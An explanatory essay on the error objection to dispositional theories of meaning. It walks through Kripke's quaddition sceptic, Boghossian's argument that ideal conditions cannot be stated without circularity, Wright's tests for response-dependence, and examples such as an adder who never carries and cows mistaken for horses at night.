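# The error objection to dispositional theories of meaning, and whether ideal conditions can be stated without circularity

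## The sceptical question about meaning and the dispositional answer

The error objection is an argument in the philosophy of language against dispositional theories of meaning, which hold that what a speaker means by a word depends on how she is disposed to use it. On such a theory, she means *horse* by "horse" because horses are what she would call by that name. The objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes, often the same ones repeatedly. A defender can reply that only dispositions under ideal conditions count, but must then describe those conditions without relying on what the speaker means. Philosophers have disputed whether anyone can do so since Saul Kripke raised the difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Paul Boghossian argued in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) that nobody can.

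### A sum that Jones has never done

Kripke begins with arithmetic. Suppose a speaker, Jones, has added many numbers but none as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so some number would always serve.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. She checks her working and gets 125 again.

A sceptic now tells her that she should have said 5. He has no quarrel with her arithmetic. His suggestion is that "+", as Jones has used it all along, never stood for addition. It stood for another function, which Kripke calls quaddition, or "quus" for short, and defines like this:

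x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quaddition give the same result for every pair of numbers Jones has met so far, so her past answers fit both equally well. The two functions give different results only for pairs she has not yet met, such as 68 and 57.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which "125" might be the right answer. It is a fact of arithmetic that 68 and 57 add up to 125, and the sceptic accepts this. Whether "125" is the right thing for Jones to say when she sees the marks "68 + 57" also depends on what she means by "+". Kripke's sceptic admits that his hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and he asks what that fact is.

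The obvious candidate is a rule that Jones learned as a child. Perhaps somebody taught her that to add x and y you count out x marbles, count out y more, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic can then raise the same doubt about "count". She may always have meant "quount", which agrees with counting for heaps of the size she has dealt with but differs for larger ones. The same doubt applies to any further instruction she cites to settle the meaning of "count".

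The puzzle does not depend on numbers either. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, retells Kripke's example of the "tabair", which is either a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a chair that is. A speaker who has never seen furniture there has applied "table" only to things that are both tables and tabairs, so the sceptic can ask what makes it the case that she meant *table* rather than *tabair*.

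Kripke frames the challenge in terms of what the speaker meant in the past because the sceptic needs his present words to mean something in order to state it. Once the sceptic has shown that no fact settled what Jones meant yesterday, he can point out that the same is true today and conclude that nobody ever means anything by any word.

Kripke did not put this forward as his own view. He described the book as expounding "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke, as it presented a problem for him", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he endorses neither the sceptical argument nor the "sceptical solution" that follows it. On that solution, people may go on ascribing meanings to one another so long as their uses of words agree, though no fact about a speaker underlies the ascription. Verheggen recalls that most early commentators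 thought Kripke had misread Wittgenstein. Discussion of the problem continued after that dispute because many philosophers found that they could not dismiss it, whoever its author was.

### What makes it so, and how anyone could tell

Boghossian argues that Kripke's sceptic is raising a constitutive question, about what meaning addition *consists in*, and not about how Jones or anyone else finds out that she means it. The sceptic frames his challenge as one about knowledge, since he keeps asking Jones to justify herself. But an ordinary sceptic about knowledge says that our evidence falls short of the facts, as when he doubts that our senses can make us sure of the world beyond them. Kripke's sceptic lets Jones consult everything about her past behaviour, her mental life and her body, as though she were omniscient, and he never questions her memory. If she still cannot point to anything that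 makes "+" stand for addition, there must be no such fact, because she already has access to all the facts there are.

Hannah Ginsborg disputes this reading in Verheggen's collection. She argues that the problem starts from Jones's inability to know that "125" is the right way to go on from her earlier uses of the sign. Crispin Wright takes a middle position. He treats the question as constitutive but holds that any good answer must also explain how people know what they mean without having to infer it. The disagreement has limited bearing on dispositional theories. A dispositionalist claims to have found the fact that makes Jones an adder, and we can ask whether that fact picks out addition without first deciding how Jones knows about it.

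"Picks out addition" needs a more exact sense. The *content* of a word or thought is what it means or is about, and it determines when the word or thought applies correctly. The *extension* of an expression is the set of things to which it correctly applies, so the extension of "green" is the set of green things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) takes the extension of "+" to be a set of triples of numbers. This set includes ⟨57, 68, 125⟩ if Jones means addition, but ⟨57, 68, 5⟩ instead if she means quaddition. Whatever fact the dispositionalist offers must determine the right set, including all the triples that Jones has never considered. Kripke also requires the fact to show why Jones is justified in answering "125", and philosophers have argued a good deal about what this requirement means.

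### From words to thoughts

One might hope to confine the sceptic's challenge to language by replying that Jones's "+" means addition because she *intends* it to, and that her intentions, unlike notation, don't need to be interpreted.

Boghossian considers two pictures of how language and thought are related. On the first, which he associates with Paul Grice, words get their meanings from the intentions and beliefs of the people who use them. On the second, which he traces to Wilfrid Sellars, thinking is a kind of inner speech, and thoughts get their content from language. A Sellarsian who gives up facts about what words mean must therefore also give up facts about what thoughts mean. Grice's followers can reply that the sceptic has so far attacked only the meanings of words, but the sceptic will then ask what makes Jones's intention an intention to add rather than to quadd.

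Colin McGinn objected in 1984 that Kripke never shows how the challenge is supposed to extend to concepts, and that extending it is far from trivial. Boghossian answers that a thought, like a sentence, has conditions under which it is correct, and that we can ask what gives those conditions to whatever state of Jones carries the thought. Appealing to further thoughts only starts a regress, and the state's past occurrences and any accompanying feelings help no more than they did with words. This argument assumes that thoughts are carried by states or events in the thinker, which Boghossian grants someone could contest. By 1990 he no longer needed the assumption, having observed that the sceptical argument relies only on features of content and not on anything about what bears it.

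So the dispositionalist has to account for thoughts as well as words. He cannot explain Jones's use of "+" by her intention to add unless he also explains that intention.

### Dispositions

Kripke's sceptic considers about ten candidate facts, including the speaker's past behaviour, images in her mind, a special feeling of meaning *plus*, and the greater simplicity of the hypothesis that she is an adder. Her dispositions are the candidate that has attracted the most attention since.

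A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way if certain circumstances arise. Glass, for example, is disposed to shatter if a rock hits it. An object can have a disposition without ever manifesting it, so a glass that never shatters is still fragile. Philosophers usually explain dispositions with a conditional. To say that Jones is disposed to do A in conditions C is to say that if she were in C, she would do A. This equation has known difficulties as a definition, but philosophers on both sides of this debate rely on it.

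Dispositions are an appealing answer to the sceptic because they cover sums Jones has never been asked to do. Her past answers fit quaddition as well as addition because they are finite in number and involve only numbers smaller than 57. But before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, it was already true that she would say "125" if asked. Someone who meant quaddition would presumably have said "5", so this disposition distinguishes Jones from a quadder.

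According to the dispositional theory, for Jones to mean addition by "+" is for her to be disposed to reply with the sum when asked a question of the form "x + y = ?". Had she meant quaddition, she would have been disposed to reply with what Kripke calls the "quum" of the two numbers. The same pattern extends to other words. In Boghossian's statement of its basic form for predicates, a speaker means a property P by a word just in case she is disposed to apply the word to things that have P.

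Boghossian thinks the dispositional view is the common core of the two most influential approaches to content of his day, although stated this baldly it can look like a view that nobody holds. In informational or causal theories, such as those of Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, a mental symbol gets its content from the things in the world that it is regularly correlated with. Conceptual-role theories, which Hartry Field and Ned Block developed, tie a word's meaning to the part it plays in a person's reasoning. Warren Goldfarb had complained that Kripke overlooked causal theories. Boghossian replies that they are a kind of dispositional theory, and that the connection is hard to see only because Kripke chose an arithmetical example. If he is right, an objection to dispositional theories as such threatens a large part of the philosophy of mind.

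### What a reductive theory may not mention

Dispositions appeal to many philosophers who want to show that meaning belongs to the natural world, in the sense that it could in principle be explained in the same terms as everything else in nature. Fragility is a disposition with no special mystery about it, and a disposition to produce one sound on hearing another looks like the same sort of thing. Verheggen notes that the effort to rescue dispositions from Kripke's sceptic was more generally an effort to preserve a reductive, naturalistic account of meaning.

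A theory is *reductive* here if it explains meaning without using the concepts of meaning, belief, intention or correctness. It can refer to sounds, marks on paper, lighting, the state of a brain, or how often a response occurs. It can also refer to sums, because the sceptic does not question arithmetic and the sum of two numbers does not depend on what anyone means. It cannot describe Jones as *understanding* the question, *trying to add*, or giving the *correct* answer.

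The ban is easy to break without noticing. Simon Blackburn proposed that, for numbers too large for Jones to handle, the answer that counts is the one she would reach by repeating procedures she is disposed to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that using a procedure means following a rule, and which rule Jones follows is what is in question. Blackburn may assume only that her answers so far conform to the rule for addition, but they also conform to the rule for quaddition.

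One could refuse the demand for a reduction. Kripke mentions the view that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, not explicable through anything else, and calls it desperate because it leaves the nature of that state a mystery. Boghossian is far more sympathetic, and ends his paper by defending the view that some facts about meaning do not reduce to other facts. The failure of dispositionalism would therefore rule out one attractive way of fitting meaning into nature, but would not by itself show that nobody means anything.

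### Three objections

Kripke's sceptic raises three objections to the dispositional answer. The finitude objection is that most numbers are too large for Jones to take in before she dies, so her dispositions fit addition no better than a function that differs from it only for numbers beyond her reach. The error objection is that Jones may be disposed to get some sums systematically wrong, in which case the theory implies that she means a function other than addition and that her mistaken answers are correct. The normativity objection is that what Jones means by "+" determines how she *ought* to answer, whereas a disposition is only a fact about how she *would* answer.

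Writers differ on how to classify the error objection. Kripke remarks that almost all the objections boil down to the one about normativity, and Boghossian likewise treats error under that heading. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry groups error with finitude, because in both cases the complaint is that dispositions fail to determine the right extension. The second grouping has the advantage that it doesn't tie the error objection to the claim that meaning issues genuine "oughts", which has long been disputed and which Boghossian himself later doubted. The objection requires only a difference between applying a word correctly and applying it incorrectly, which reductionists such as Fodor and Ruth Millikan accept, as do their critics. The finitude objection may even depend on the error objection, since Jared Warren, who defends a dispositional theory, concedes that his solution to the problem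 of very large numbers works only if he can first deal with error.

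## Why systematic mistakes defeat the simple dispositional theory

### The adder who never carries

Smith adds in columns, as most people learn to at school, except that she never carries. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down the 8, adds 1 and 1 to get 2, and answers 28. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses her to illustrate the error objection, and real schoolchildren make similar mistakes. If she writes out the total of the leftmost column in full, since there is no further column to carry into, she will answer 68 + 57 with 115, where Jones said 125.

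Anyone marking Smith's homework would say that she means addition and is bad at it. A simple dispositionalist cannot say this. On his theory a speaker means whichever function her answers fit, and Smith's answers fit a function perfectly well. Call it carryless addition:

carryless sum of x and y = (x + y) − (10u + 100t + 1,000h + …)

Here u is 1 if the two digits in the units column add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The letters t and h are defined in the same way for the tens and the hundreds, and so on for every column except the leftmost. For 19 and 19 this gives 38 − 10 = 28. Carryless addition has exactly one value for every pair of numbers, and if the theory is right, carryless addition is what Smith means by "+". Her answer of 28 is then correct, and so is every other answer she is disposed to give.

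A reductive theory cannot appeal to what Smith is trying to do, so the dispositionalist cannot reply that she is obviously trying to add. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar speaker, who answers 6 + 5 with 10, 6 + 6 with 11 and 6 + 7 with 12, and quotes Kripke's remark that for a dispositionalist "the function someone means is to be read off from his dispositions".

Boghossian observes that we are entitled to say that someone means addition if she has answered most of the problems put to her so far with the sum. He offers this as a condition for asserting the claim, but a dispositionalist could try to adapt it to say what makes the claim true. Smith would then mean addition as long as most of the answers she is disposed to give are sums.

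Smith gets most sums right only when the numbers are short. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits from 0 to 9, 55 add up to 9 or less. In a two-digit sum, only the units column can produce a carry that she will miss, so if the digits are random she gets about 55% of these sums right. A three-digit sum has two columns where she can miss a carry, so she gets only about 30% right (0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025). In general, she gets 0.55^(n−1) of n-digit sums right, which for ten-digit numbers is less than one in two hundred.

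A majority rule would therefore count Smith as an adder when the numbers have two digits but not when they have three, although she is doing the same thing in both cases. Pooling all her sums doesn't help, because the result then depends on how many long ones we include. In any case, if we are looking for the function with the most matches, carryless addition will always do at least as well as addition, because it fits all of her answers.

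### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Boghossian's own example is a perceptual mistake. A speaker is disposed to call horses "horse", but on a dark enough night she is also disposed to call a cow "horse" if it looks enough like a horse. On the simple theory, which Boghossian calls crude, her word therefore expresses the property of being a horse or a cow, rather than the property of being a horse.

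Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory turns an ordinary meaning into a list, joined by "or", of the right things and the things that speakers mistake for them. "Horse or cow" is too broad, because speakers don't mistake most cows for horses in daylight. The meaning should be something more like *horse or horsey-looking cow on a dark night*. This refinement doesn't solve the problem, because "horse" still applies to some cows, and the same cow can fall under the word at night but not during the day.

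Mistakes like this recur because bad lighting and good disguises have a predictable effect on creatures with similar eyes and brains. Boghossian suggests that this makes magicians possible. For the same reason, a speaker gains little by consulting her neighbours, since the same cow would fool them too. The problem isn't limited to "horse". For almost any word that we apply by looking, there is some possible lookalike that we would mistake for the real thing under some condition.

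Boghossian finds two faults in the crude theory. It wrongly includes cows in the extension of "horse". It also makes error impossible by definition, because it equates the correct way for a speaker to use a word with the way she is disposed to use it. On this view, whatever seems right to her is right, and Wittgenstein often remarked that the idea of correctness would then make no sense.

A theory can have either of these faults without the other, though Boghossian calls them closely related. Suppose a speaker has such good eyesight that she calls all and only horses "horse", even in the dark. The crude theory gives her word the right extension, but it still implies that she could not have been mistaken. If she had been disposed to call some cows "horse", her word would have covered those cows. The majority rule leaves room for error, because it counts any answer that differs from most of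 the others as wrong. But it assigns the wrong extension to the words of anyone who errs often enough, such as a night watchman on a dairy farm who usually sees the cows in the dark and mistakes them for horses.

The crude theory's more serious fault is that it makes error impossible. A theory of meaning might remain defensible despite odd results for a few words, but this one implies that no word can be used incorrectly. Even reductionists accept that words have incorrect uses, and Blackburn (1984) thinks no philosopher can seriously deny it.

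Boghossian was surprised at how little his colleagues appreciated this. He quotes Ned Block, who had written that conceptual-role theorists must decide whether a word's role is the one people actually give it or an idealized version. Block knew of no discussion of the matter and preferred not to comment. Boghossian thought the question was already settled, because Kripke's objection defeats a theory based on people's actual dispositions.

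The point is now widely accepted. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, calls the naive theory "decisively refuted". Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, defends his own dispositional theory but agrees that error refutes the view that to mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum, and arguably the crude account of "horse" as well.

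### Why slips are less of a threat

Jones can add, but late on a Friday she forgets to carry and answers 68 + 57 with 115. Nobody would conclude that she means carryless addition, and the simple theory can nearly explain why not. If we ask her again, she will say 125, as she would on almost any other occasion. So the dispositionalist can define a slip as an answer that differs from what the speaker would usually say to the same question. This definition does not cover Smith's mistake, because she will say 28 however often we ask, even after checking her working.

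Slips are still a problem for the theory, because it required Jones to give the sum whenever someone asks, and she sometimes fails to. Båve lists things that might get in her way, including fatigue, inattention, drugs and neural noise, as when a neuron fails to fire despite receiving the right input. He handles neural noise by requiring only that a speaker respond in the right way sufficiently often.

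Berg raises the subtler difficulty that every one-off mistake fits some function or other. Suppose someone says "2 + 2 = 4" thousands of times and "2 + 2 = 9" once. She may have slipped, or she may have used "+" just that once for a function that takes 2 and 2 to 9, much as someone who nearly always uses "bank" for financial institutions may occasionally mean the side of a river. The natural reply is that a second meaning would appear as a second stable pattern in her use, whereas a slip belongs to no pattern.

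Berg objects that if a speaker has stable patterns for using "bank" in both senses and tells us that the shop is next to the bank, the patterns don't settle whether she has said something false about a financial institution or something true about a riverbank. And surely people can use a symbol in a new way on a single occasion.

This is a fair point, but the two kinds of error raise very different problems for the dispositionalist. Jones's answers regularly agree with addition, and the dispositionalist has to explain why that pattern should count for more than the exception, whereas Smith's regular pattern is itself the mistake.

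### Perhaps Smith means something else

A bolder dispositionalist will accept that Smith means carryless addition and that the walker in the dark means *horse or horsey-looking cow on a dark night*. On this view, they look mistaken only because we have assumed that they mean what we do. Paul Coates defends a version of this reply in *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation*, arguing that for many ordinary words, a speaker cannot coherently be said to be disposed to make systematic mistakes. He does not extend this claim to all of language.

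The reply is sometimes right. Cipher clerks used to add code numbers digit by digit without carrying, and for them 28 was the correct answer to 19 + 19. If a small child calls every four-legged animal "dog", even in good light and at close range, her word may mean something broader than ours.

Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, suggests that we can tell these cases from Smith's by looking at the rest of what the speaker is disposed to say. The speaker is disposed to call a distant, badly lit raccoon a "cat". He is also disposed, more firmly, to call it a "raccoon" once he gets closer and the light improves, and to agree that cats don't turn into raccoons when the light improves. The first disposition conflicts with the others, so it counts as a mistake. If a speaker's more entrenched dispositions had all favoured quaddition, Jackman would accept that she meant quaddition, however surprising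 that might be.

We can put Smith to the same test by asking her for 5 + 5 + 10. If she starts from the left, she gets 10 and then 20. If she starts from the right, she gets 15, and then adds 5 to 15 without carrying and gets 10. We could also have her lay out two rows of 19 marbles and count them all. If she is troubled to find 38 marbles, or to find that the order of adding matters, then her answer of 28 to 19 + 19 conflicts with other things she is disposed to say about "+". If none of this bothers her, and she insists that marbles are irrelevant, then perhaps she does mean carryless addition, but most people who forget to carry would not react that way.

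For these people the accepting reply has an implausible consequence. Suppose a teacher points to the missing 1, and Smith says "oh yes", thanks him, crosses out 28 and writes 38. According to the reply, 28 was correct. So the teacher talked her into using "+" for a different function rather than correcting an error, and she was confused to thank him. Berg requires that any account of meaning not reduce a supposed mistake to a mere sign of a change in meaning, and here the reply would always do that.

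The reply makes regret just as strange. If Smith sells two coats at £19 each and charges £28 for the pair, she will be £10 short, and when she finds out she will wish she had added correctly. But according to the reply she didn't miscalculate, so she can regret losing the money but not miscalculating. Similarly, the walker who gets closer to her "horse" and hears it moo will take back what she said, even though it was true if her word covered cows like this one all along.

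The accepting reply also has trouble with disagreement. When a farmhand who knows the herd tells the walker, "That's not a horse," they seem to be contradicting each other. On the accepting reply, both are right, because each uses "horse" for a different property. The same goes for two accountants who keep getting different totals from the same figures. The longer each sticks to his own total, the stronger the case that they don't disagree at all, which seems backwards.

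A defender can answer that people are also disposed to correct themselves. Smith is disposed to write 28, and she is disposed to cross it out when someone points to the missing 1. This is true and may well be his best reply, but he is no longer defending the simple theory. Writing 28 fits carryless addition and accepting 38 fits addition, so he has given her disposition to accept correction priority over her disposition to write 28.

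### Which dispositions count

Dispositionalists therefore need a way to treat some dispositions as better guides to meaning than others. Jackman keeps all the dispositions and weighs them against one another. He thinks Kripke's arguments succeed against anyone who identifies meaning with a privileged set of dispositions.

Båve chooses a less demanding disposition. Nobody thinks that meaning *prime* by "prime" requires a disposition to tell, of every number, whether it is prime. Similarly, he suggests, meaning addition may require only a disposition to infer that there are m + n things that are F or G from the premises that there are m Fs, n Gs and nothing that is both. Smith could have this disposition and still answer 19 + 19 with 28, and we could then call her answer a mistake.

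It is less clear that this works for "horse". Båve proposes that having the concept consists in being disposed to apply it in response to certain perceptions, but a horsey-looking cow on a dark night produces roughly the same perceptions. The proposal therefore leaves unexplained why the extension of "horse" excludes the cow. Båve sets aside the general question of how dispositions determine extensions because he believes others have answered it. He works out a detailed theory only for the concept *and*. That theory mentions what a person considers and what reasons she has, so it is not reductive in the sense that Kripke's sceptic demands.

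Most dispositionalists have instead tried to select the relevant dispositions by their circumstances. On this view, meaning depends on what the speaker would say in daylight, or when she is sober and well rested. Berg, following Andrea Guardo, asks what privileges these dispositions over the ones she has when she is tired and drunk. The dispositionalist can't reply that she gets things right when she is sober, because her dispositions were supposed to determine what counts as getting things right.

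## What ideal conditions must achieve without mentioning meaning

Kripke quickly dismisses the idea that a dispositional theory could count only the right dispositions, remarking that "a little experimentation" will show how futile it is. Boghossian shares his pessimism but thinks such an influential approach deserves an argument. He begins by working out what a successful selection of dispositions would have to do.

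### Property M

Boghossian requires a property, M, that a speaker's disposition has if and only if it is a disposition to apply the word correctly. The description of M must be reductive, free of what he calls semantic and intentional terms. A dispositionalist who found such a property could say that only the dispositions with M fix what the speaker means. The walker's disposition to call horses "horse" would have M, and her disposition to call certain cows "horse" at night would not. Her word would then have the right extension, and she could still make mistakes by acting on dispositions without M.

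Every disposition with M must be correct, since otherwise the disjunction problem returns. Boghossian argues that this is not enough, though people occasionally suggest it is, because we would then know some of what the word applies to but not whether we had all of it.

Jones, for example, adds perfectly well. Let M be the property a disposition has when it is a disposition to answer a sum in which no column comes to 10 or more. All her dispositions with M give the right answer, and we have described M in purely arithmetical terms. But her answers to these sums fit carryless addition just as well as addition. To tell the two apart, we also need her disposition to answer 68 + 57 with 125, which lacks M. So the property that defines ideal conditions must belong to all the correct dispositions and only to them.

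Smith, who never carries, presents a further difficulty. If she would not answer 19 + 19 with 38 in any circumstances, her correct dispositions would cover only sums without carrying. Even a property that picked out exactly those dispositions would not settle whether she meant addition. A theory of this kind therefore requires that Smith be disposed to say 38 in *some* circumstances, however rare.

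One candidate for M is agreement with the dispositions of the speaker's community, which Crispin Wright proposed in 1980 and seems later to have given up. It fails because the cow that fools the speaker would fool the rest of the community too. Boghossian also wonders whether anyone could state the proposal without intentional terms. Agreement is a sign of truth only if people have not colluded, and it is hard to explain collusion without mentioning what people believe or intend.

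Boghossian adds that a disposition with M must amount to something that deserves to be called a correctness condition, which speakers would be inherently motivated to satisfy. Kripke and Blackburn doubt that any disposition could do this, however well we choose it. Boghossian is less sure, because if we could establish, without begging the question, that a speaker's cognitive mechanisms were functioning properly, we might learn from her dispositions in that state how she would *ideally* respond. He doesn't pursue the question because he thinks these theories already fail to get the extension right.

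### Conditions in which Neil cannot be wrong

Most dispositionalists have looked for M in the circumstances in which a speaker responds. Boghossian imagines a thinker, Neil, who has a mental symbol "horse" that means *horse* and who makes the same mistakes as the walker. Suppose there are conditions, O, in which Neil cannot misidentify what is in front of him. He will then believe that he is looking at a horse only if he is, so we could work out what his symbol means from what he is disposed to apply it to when O holds.

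For this to work in general, there must be conditions that make the following true for any subject S and any concept R:

If O holds, then: if S judges that x is R, x is R.

Boghossian calls this an optimality equation. He considers only judgements about things the subject can perceive, partly for simplicity and partly because dispositional theories are strongest there. The conditions must exclude error, since otherwise Neil might apply "horse" to a cow even in O. We must also be able to state them without semantic or intentional terms, since otherwise the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. Boghossian argues that no conditions can meet both requirements.

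Either requirement is easy to meet alone. If O is "whatever conditions make S right", then S cannot be wrong in O. But this specification is uninformative. To find out whether O held when Neil called the animal in the dark field a horse, we would first have to know whether the animal was in the extension of his symbol, and his dispositions in O were supposed to determine that.

We could instead say that O holds when S is sober and it is daylight. We can check both conditions without knowing what Neil means. Yet a sober man in daylight can mistake a mule for a horse, and daylight makes Smith no less likely to forget to carry when he adds. We can also require that Neil be close to the animal and see it clearly, but a good enough imitation could still fool him. If we then add that nothing may *mislead* him, we are again excluding error by definition.

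Taken literally, though, the two requirements are easier to satisfy together than Boghossian supposes. Let O be the condition of being under general anaesthetic. We can describe this condition in medical terms, without mentioning meaning, and Neil makes no false judgements in O because he makes no judgements at all. But he doesn't call horses "horse" in O either, so we can't learn what his symbol means from his dispositions there. The equation therefore needs a second half, which says that if x is R and S considers the matter in O, S will judge that x is R. This matches the earlier point that all of the correct dispositions must have M.

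Suppose instead that O is the condition of standing in a paddock that contains only horses. Neil cannot call a cow "horse" there, and the description of O uses no semantic terms. But in that paddock he would use a symbol that meant *animal* in the same way. We also chose the paddock because we already knew that his symbol meant *horse*. Otherwise, we would not have known which animals to let in. So a theory can be circular even if its description of O contains no semantic terms, because we may have relied on the speaker's meaning to choose O.

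### Wright's tests

Crispin Wright developed a set of tests that rule out tricks like these, although his purpose was to find out which qualities depend on our judgements about them. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts, but disagree about whether the gods love them because they are pious or they are pious because the gods love them. Wright asks a similar question about colour. People in good conditions judge things to be red when those things are red. This may be because good conditions help people detect a colour that is there anyway, or because their judgements determine what counts as red.

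He starts from an equation like Boghossian's, but with both halves:

If conditions C hold, then: x is red if and only if S judges that x is red.

Wright's equation states the conditions first because bringing them about may change the thing under observation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives the example of a chameleon that is red while it sits on a green carpet in the dark, and turns green when someone switches on the light to look at it. The chameleon was red in the dark, although nobody would have judged it red in good light. The equation avoids this problem because it covers the chameleon's colour only when the conditions hold.

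Wright thinks that the equation must pass four tests if our best judgements determine which things are red. Anyone who has the concept *red* must be able to know a priori (by reflection alone, without investigating the world) that the equation is true. The conditions must be *substantial*, so "whatever it takes to judge colours correctly" is not enough. They must also be *independent*, meaning that they may not presuppose any facts about which things are red. The paddock fails this test because we filled it by consulting the extension of "horse". Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the equation passes the other tests. Wright adds this test because of cases like pain. If you judge that you are in pain then you are, and anyone with the concept knows this, but the reason may simply be that people are directly aware of their pains.

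It may seem odd that a priori knowledge could show that colour depends on judgement. As the course notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* explain, a substantial equation links two logically independent things, so we need some account of how anyone could know it a priori. A natural answer is that the link is part of the concept *red*. If the equation were an empirical truth, we ought to be able to conceive of something being red although our best judgement was that it was not.

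Wright thinks colour passes this test. His conditions require that the object be in full view, not too far away, and lit as it would be outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must have normal eyesight, know which object is in question, attend to it, possess the colour concept and have no doubts about whether the conditions hold. Wright asks for statistically normal conditions rather than ideal ones because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks "ideal conditions" would turn out to mean whatever conditions lead to correct judgements, which would make the equation trivial.

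A dispositionalist about meaning can borrow the cloudy summer's day from this list, and probably the normal eyesight. But he cannot say that the observer *knows* which object is in question, *doubts* nothing relevant or has the *concept* of red, because all of these involve content. Wright can say so because he isn't trying to reduce colour to anything else, and because none of these conditions presupposes which things are red. If we apply his independence test to meaning, however, we can't presuppose any facts about meaning, which rules out about half of his list.

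### When the judgement is about meaning itself

Wright nevertheless believed that something like his account of colour could work for intention and meaning. On this view, if Jones judges in the right conditions that she means addition by "+", her judgement helps to determine that she does. The conditions require that she has the relevant concepts, is paying attention and is not deceiving herself.

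The requirement about self-deception causes trouble, since people can deceive themselves in endlessly many ways. A condition that excludes them all excludes whatever might make Jones wrong about her own mind, so it is no longer substantial. Wright therefore removes the requirement from the list and presumes that people are not deceiving themselves unless their conduct suggests that they are. Jones's judgement then settles by default what she means, though her later behaviour can overturn it. As a result, the equation is no longer certain a priori, and Wright claims only that it is reasonable a priori to believe it.

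Boghossian's more basic objection is that a judgement must have a content before it can determine anything. Jones's judgement that she means addition can settle the meaning of "+" only if it is already about addition and not quaddition. Appealing to a further judgement would start the same regress that arose for Jones's intentions. So it cannot be true in general that judgements determine content, though Boghossian allows that they might determine what is fashionable, and perhaps even what is red.

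Hossein Khani (2020) replies that this objection depends on an unjustified reductionist reading of Wright. Wright never promised to explain content in terms that leave content out, and he uses the concept *red* on both sides of his equation for colour. But it isn't obvious that this answers Boghossian. His complaint is about what makes a judgement have the content it has, and we can ask that whether or not we hope for a reduction. A dispositionalist of the kind that Kripke's sceptic discusses is a reductionist, so he cannot use Hossein Khani's reply.

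### Can anyone be infallible about shape?

Boghossian also argues against optimality equations without relying on the ban on semantic terms. Some properties seem wholly objective, meaning that their nature does not depend on anyone's abilities or judgements. Shape is the standard example. If whether a tile is square does not depend on what anyone thinks, then no one's judgement can guarantee that it is square, however good the conditions. Yet a dispositional theory needs an optimality equation for every concept, so it would have to treat shape like pain, as something people are bound to be right about in favourable conditions.

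Wright's tests support the contrast. We can often see what colour a thing is at a glance, but we need to look at a tile from several angles to judge its shape, since a square can look like a rhombus from one side. The ideal conditions would therefore have to require that the tile keep its shape while the observer walks round it, which presupposes facts about shape. Wright suggests we could avoid this by having several people look at once from different positions. But we can also check whether a tile is square by measuring its sides and angles, and if the measurements conflict with how it looks, we go by the measurements. Wright thinks it is a fact of experience that the two usually agree, so nobody could know it merely by having the concept *square*.

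Boghossian overstates his claim when he says that we should not expect such equations for objective properties even if O could contain semantic terms. "Whatever conditions make S right" would give a true equation for shape as easily as for anything else, and he makes the same point about colour later in the paper. His claim must be that no *substantial* conditions guarantee true judgements about shape.

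A dispositionalist can accept that shape is objective and still resist the argument. On his theory, a speaker's judgements in O determine which property she means by "square", not whether a tile is square. If she were disposed in O to apply the word to oblong tiles, the tiles would still be oblong, but her word would not mean *square*. Her judgements in O would therefore be guaranteed to be right because of how her word gets its meaning, even though shape doesn't depend on her.

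I think this is the right distinction for him to draw, but it commits him to saying that nobody who has the concept *square* could misjudge a square in O, which many people will find hard to accept. That would be absurd if O were a glance in daylight, and less absurd if O included careful measurement, although people misread rulers too. Boghossian recognizes that the argument will not persuade anyone who already doubts that there are wholly objective properties, and he then offers another that does not assume them.

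### Could the conditions be an empirical discovery?

Boghossian asks for an optimality equation that is true a priori, which may seem too demanding. Water is H2O, but nobody could have discovered that just by thinking about the concept *water*. Perhaps psychologists will one day discover which conditions matter for meaning. A dispositionalist who can't yet say what O is would then be no worse off than someone who talked about water before modern chemistry.

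Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, argues that this would not answer Kripke. Kripke is not explicit about what kind of reduction he has in mind, but he starts by casting doubt on whether the notion of meaning makes sense at all. To answer him, a dispositionalist must make sense of that notion by analysing it. The chemists' discovery did not make sense of the concept of water in this way. They could test samples because they already understood the word "water" well enough to know which samples to collect. Guardo adds that because the dispositionalist's analysis has to make sense of the concept of meaning, it must not use that concept.

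I find this convincing as an account of what Kripke's sceptic demands. But someone who takes for granted that people mean things by their words, and wants to know what this consists in, could reasonably look for an empirical reduction.

Psychologists might test thousands of people and find that they never misapply common words to objects less than two metres away, in light above a certain brightness, after eight hours' sleep. The psychologists would need to know what the words meant in order to score the answers, but this would not be circular, just as it was not circular for chemists to rely on recognizing water when they investigated what it was. However, the result would fit two explanations equally well. What people say in these conditions might determine what they mean, or their words might already have meanings, and people in these conditions might be good at applying them correctly.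 This is Wright's question about colour again, and a perfect score would not settle it. We identify water with H2O on the basis of more than a correlation, because the structure of the molecule helps to explain why water behaves as it does. The psychologists would similarly have to show that dispositions in their chosen conditions explain what we ordinarily use meaning to explain.

Treating the dispositional account as an empirical discovery does not avoid the argument from shape either. Kripke held that if water is H2O, then it is necessarily H2O, even though people had to discover it. If meaning *square* by a word likewise consisted in having certain dispositions in O, then a speaker who meant *square* could not misapply the word in O, whether or not anyone could know this a priori.

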